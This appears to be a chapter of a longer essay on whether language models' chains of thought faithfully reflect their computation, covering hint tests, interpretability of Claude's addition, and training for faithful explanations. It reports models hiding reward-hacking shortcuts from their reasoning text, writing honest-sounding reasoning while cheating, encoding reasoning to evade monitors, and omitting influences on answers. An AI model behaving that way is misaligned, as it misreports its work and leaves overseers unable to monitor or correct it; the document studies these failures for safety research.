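Researchers at Anthropic found a clear mismatch between how a model did a very simple task and how it described its method. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a substitute from sparse features for parts of the network, as Lin and colleagues later did for Leela, and followed the features that contributed to the answer. One path estimated the sum at about 92. A parallel path worked out only the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to the estimate.

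When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it gave the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. This is partly right, because the last digit depends on the 6 and the 9, but the traced paths do not carry a 1. The schoolbook method still justifies the answer because it proves that 95 is correct, much as the endgame table justifies king to d6.

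Training could easily have produced this mismatch. A model that learns to predict text will learn whatever arithmetic produces the right digits, and it will learn to explain addition from people's explanations. The evidence comes from small sums in one model, and the substitute only partly reproduces the network. The result also would not apply to a model that adds two long numbers in writing, one column at a time. That model would write down each carried digit and use it in the next column, so the schoolbook description could be true.

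### Planting a reason

Researchers rarely know enough about a network to compare its self-report with the full computation. The hint test avoids this problem by planting one cause they know about.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say A.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to another option, say C. The prompt might mention that a professor favours C, or include a tag that marks C as correct.
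3. Keep the cases in which the answer changes to C.
4. Count how often the reasoning text acknowledges the hint in those cases.

Since only the hint differs between the two prompts, it is the likely cause of the change. Models also change their answers by chance, so the test needs a correction. For example, if adding hints moves 100 answers to the hinted option, and repeating the questions without hints moves 20 there, then the hints caused about 80 of the changes. If the model acknowledges the hint in 25 of the 100 cases, that is 25% of all the changes but about 31% of those the hints caused.

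In the best-known study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, notes that the chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that acknowledged it, so length was not a sign of completeness. Chen and colleagues also found that when reward training taught a model to exploit hints, it mentioned them in its chain of thought less than 2% of the time.

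Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose parameters are public. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These figures look much better than those from 2025, but part of the difference may be due to the scoring. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

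The kind of hint can matter even more. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A single percentage is therefore a poor measure of how faithful a model's reasoning text is in general.

A companion study, Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), looked separately at the reasoning text and the final answer that users see. It covered 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong option that the hint suggested.

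| Reasoning text | Final answer | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the hint | Mentions the hint | 32.4% |
| Mentions the hint | Does not | 55.4% |
| Does not | Mentions the hint | 0.5% |
| Does not | Does not | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the final answers would have missed most of the mentions. The exact figures are less certain because Young searched for keywords, some of which, such as "pattern", "sequence" and "source", also turn up in ordinary discussions of science questions. The cases may also include wrong answers that the model would have given without the hint. A short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning for ordinary reasons too, so the title's suggestion that models withhold what they know may not explain the missing mentions.

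### Is leaving out the hint unfaithful?

A model might describe its reasoning correctly without mentioning a hint. Suppose the hint is a professor's opinion, which leads the model to examine option C first, and the model then works through an argument for C that determines its answer. Its explanation includes the argument but not the hint that led the model to look for it. Every short explanation leaves out most of the causes, and the hint may be one of those left out.

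Whether the omission matters depends on what someone wants explained. If they want to know why the model chose C rather than A, the answer it gives without the hint, a text that doesn't mention the hint leaves out the only thing that differed. The same text may still accurately describe the steps that led from the question to C. To test that, researchers have to change the steps. Lanham and colleagues, whose work Young describes, cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes or reworded them, then checked whether the answer changed. How much the answer depended on the text varied considerably from task to task.

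A text that mentions a hint is not necessarily faithful either. In the companion study, the reasoning text contained a matching keyword in 97.5% of the cases where the hint was a professor's opinion. In *Lie to Me*, a language model that judged the full texts counted only 53.9% of such cases as acknowledging the hint's influence. Young points out that the two measures differ in several ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that a text can mention the professor and then give another reason for the answer.

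The same distinction explains why responses from 11 models mentioned hints in only 20.7% of 1,908 trials in Mehta's *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026). Mehta counted every trial, including those in which the model ignored the hint and answered correctly. A faithful explanation need not mention a hint that made no difference, so the 20.7% figure does not measure how often the explanations were faithful.

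### When self-reports are least reliable

A self-report has little connection to the computation if the network could have reached the answer without writing anything. Claude's addition is one example. Young reports another, in which Boppana and colleagues used probes to show that models often settle on an answer early in a chain of thought and then keep writing as if they were still deciding.

Models can now solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied this ability at OpenAI in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They found that it improves with some changes of architecture and with lower perplexity, which means that the model predicts text better after its first stage of training. They call the ability an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring through the chain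 of thought to get harder as models become more intelligent. draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the link with perplexity in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers had already noticed that OpenAI's Astra model reasons less in visible text. The remaining text may still be accurate, but it can explain less of how the model reached its answer.

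Asking a model for its reasons after it has answered creates another problem, because many different explanations may fit the finished answer. After each response, Mehta asked the model whether it had noticed any hints and whether they had influenced its reasoning. In 99.4% of the trials the model confirmed that it had noticed one, which Mehta takes as evidence that models see hints and choose not to report them. But the question tells the model what to look for, and the hint is still in the conversation, so a "yes" shows that the model can find the hint now, but not that the hint affected the earlier answer.

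Models may also agree too readily. In a separate condition, Mehta told models to look for hints and report them before they answered. They then mentioned every hint in the main experiment, but they also reported hints in 68.2% of 220 trials that contained none. The instruction lowered their accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and made them more likely to follow misleading hints. Interpreting the 99.4% requires knowing how often models say "yes" to the follow-up question when there was no hint.

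Finally, a model may have no access to the cause of its answer. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted words into questions and checked whether the answer changed. One question is why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. In the paper's illustration, the answer changes from "to be helpful" to "to take credit" when the word "secretly" is inserted. Before any special training, the two models in the study were almost as likely to mention words that had made no difference as words that had changed the answer. The models could read the inserted word in the prompt, but they apparently could not report its effect, which would require knowing what they would have answered without it.

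### When training rewards the wording

If training rewards or penalizes a model's written reasoning, that reasoning can change without a matching change in behaviour. Google saw this happen in a training run where a penalty for shortcuts (ways of earning the reward without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

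Over the run, features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more frequent, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning text. Someone who judged the run by the reasoning text would have thought the problem was shrinking. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of which were unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of which were unmentioned.

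In a similar Google run where the penalty was no longer based on the model's reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the earlier drop in mentions. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any released model, and the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. The direction is what one would expect, because it is easier for a model to stop writing about a shortcut than to stop taking one that still earns a reward.

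Training can also influence the text less directly. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), researchers trained open models on tasks where cheating earned a reward. Some runs included a common penalty for drifting too far from the text the model would originally have written. With the penalty, the models learned to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. One plausible explanation is that the original models seldom wrote about cheating, so honest-sounding text drew a smaller penalty.

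DeepSeek used the same kind of penalty for R1-Zero, but gave it a small weight and replaced the comparison model every 400 steps, so the effect may have been slight. R1's training put more direct pressure on its wording. DeepSeek rewarded the model for keeping to one language and scored the whole response, including the reasoning, for harmlessness. It scored only the final summary for helpfulness, to interfere less with the reasoning. Anyone who uses a chain of thought as evidence should find out which parts of it the developers rewarded.

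### People's reports of their own reasons

Psychologists had found similar failures in people long before. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. No shopper mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have affected the choice, almost everyone denied it.

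This is close to a hint test, with position as the hint. When asked directly, the shoppers denied an influence that the experiment had demonstrated. Mehta got the opposite replies from language models, which sometimes report a hint that was never there, but the shoppers' replies were no more informative.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often cannot observe what caused their choice, and instead give a reason that seems plausible to them. If so, an outsider who knows only the situation should suggest much the same reasons, and in several experiments outsiders did. On their account, a correct report isn't evidence that the person observed the cause, because common-sense theories of why people do things are often right.

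Mayne and colleagues ran a similar test on language models, using substitute explanations. The substitutes kept most but not all of the benefit, so most of what a model's own explanations convey is available to an outsider.

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied to Nisbett and Wilson in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They argued that reports are much more trustworthy when people say what they are thinking during a task than when they explain themselves later. A model's chain of thought differs in a similar way from a reason it gives afterwards. The comparison is limited, though, because a person who thinks aloud could usually have done the task in silence, whereas a language model's written steps become part of the input for everything it writes next.

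### Tasks that need written steps

That difference is the best reason to trust some chains of thought. A typical language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can perform before it writes the next token. If a problem needs more, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues tested this in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). In an ordinary hint test, the model can copy the suggested option without mentioning it. The researchers made the hinted behaviour harder, so that the model had to work something out to use the hint. The models then tended to write the calculation in their reasoning text, and they needed considerable help to hide it from another model monitoring that text. The low rates in simple hint tests therefore shouldn't be applied to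 problems that a model can solve only by writing out its reasoning.

Even text that the model needs to reach its answer can mislead a reader, because the model may use words in an unusual way. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that language models can encode reasoning in text that looks ordinary. In a milder example, R1-Zero mixed languages in text that worked well enough for the model but was hard for people to follow. A direct check is to change a written step and see whether the answer changes as the step's apparent meaning implies. If the text gives a subtotal of 40 and the experimenter changes it to 50, the final total should normally rise by 10.

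It would also be reassuring if models could not easily control what they write while reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, from March 2026, found that leading models had little such control. That conclusion has since weakened. Wang, Low and colleagues found that reward training and training on text written by other models can increase this control, and Cheng observes that it is very strong in Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was released before OpenAI's test was available. Models are also getting better at reasoning without writing, so tasks that need written steps today may stop needing them.

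### Models that can predict themselves

Some self-reports contain information that an outsider lacks. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) cites evidence from Binder and colleagues, who found that a model predicted its own output for a given input more accurately than another model could.

Such predictions rule out the simplest version of the outsider account, in which a model has no information about itself that another model wouldn't have. But a model can correctly predict what it will do without information about why it will do it. It might even make the prediction by partly working out the answer. Claude could have predicted that it would answer 95 and still described the wrong method.

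Hase and Potts also cite Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models to report how they weigh different considerations, for example when choosing between imaginary apartments. These reports are closer to explanations. If a model reports giving natural light twice the weight of floor space, researchers can vary both and check whether its choices fit. They can confirm the weights without learning how the network combines them.

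### Training for faithful explanations

If rewarding the wrong wording can make reasoning text less faithful, a better reward may make it more faithful. Hase and Potts try this with a prediction test. They ask a model a question with a cue, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and again without it. A second model reads the question with the cue and the first model's reasoning and answer, then predicts what the first model answered without the cue. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful. If it is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state that the cue influenced it, trying up to ten times until the prediction succeeds. Training then makes the successful texts more likely and the unsuccessful ones less likely.

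The score has to discourage a model from blaming the cue every time. Hase and Potts therefore use

G = √(recall × specificity)

Recall is the share of influenced answers that the second model flags, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it does not flag. If recall is 60% and specificity is 90%, G is √(0.6 × 0.9), or about 73%. A model that flagged every answer as influenced by the cue could have perfect recall, but its specificity and G would be zero.

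Training improved the score by about 35 points. The gain was only about 2 points on a broader test of prediction accuracy, which used related questions, such as the same question with "most" replaced by "least". The improvement also did not carry over to cues against an option instead of for one. The models seem to have learned to report a particular kind of influence. This is useful if developers know what influence to look for, but it gives them much less reason to trust the models' explanations of a method that nobody anticipated.

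Cheah and colleagues tested separately whether models can detect an influence on their decisions and whether they mention it. They first trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their decision. The correlation between these answers and the truth rose from near zero to over 0.66. But when the same models explained their decisions in their own words, they still struggled to mention the influential words. So a model can learn which words affect it without its explanations reflecting this. It may not have learned this through introspection, because another model trained on the same labels might also have learned which words tend to change answers.

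The researchers then directly rewarded explanations for mentioning a word that had changed the model's answer or leaving out a word that had not. The correlation between a word's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation rose to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on question sets not used in training. For example, suppose 50 inserted words changed the answer and 50 did not. If the explanations left out 10 of the first group and mentioned 7 of the second, the correlation would be about 0.66.

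Training to report random words helped only one of the two models report a user's opinion, and training to report opinions helped neither model report random words. Like the results of Hase and Potts, this suggests that the models learned something narrower than how to explain themselves.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a more general reward that doesn't require anyone to choose the cues. It favours reasoning text that reduces uncertainty about the model's output. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, in one case because of training against a monitor, and it made the reasoning more useful in all three. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models with undamaged reasoning. This may be enough for monitoring, but as evidence of faithfulness it has the same weakness as other prediction tests.

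Training can also make an explanation true by changing the behaviour it describes. Pres and colleagues distinguish objectives that adjust a model's self-description to fit its behaviour from objectives that do the reverse. Both make the model more consistent. In Cheah and colleagues' experiment, a model could also have earned the reward by no longer being influenced by the inserted words and never mentioning them. That would be an improvement in many applications, but it would not show how the original model decided. Hase and Potts reduce this risk by adding to the training data some of the model's answers to the questions without cues, which helps keep those answers stable.

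The most useful self-description from a self-taught system would cover its internal computation as well as its answers. One example from Pres and colleagues is a model stating how activation patching would change its output. If Claude had this skill, it should be able to predict that, when it adds, disturbing the path for the last digit would spoil the 5 in 95 but leave the estimate of the sum roughly intact. Researchers could then disturb that path and check the prediction.
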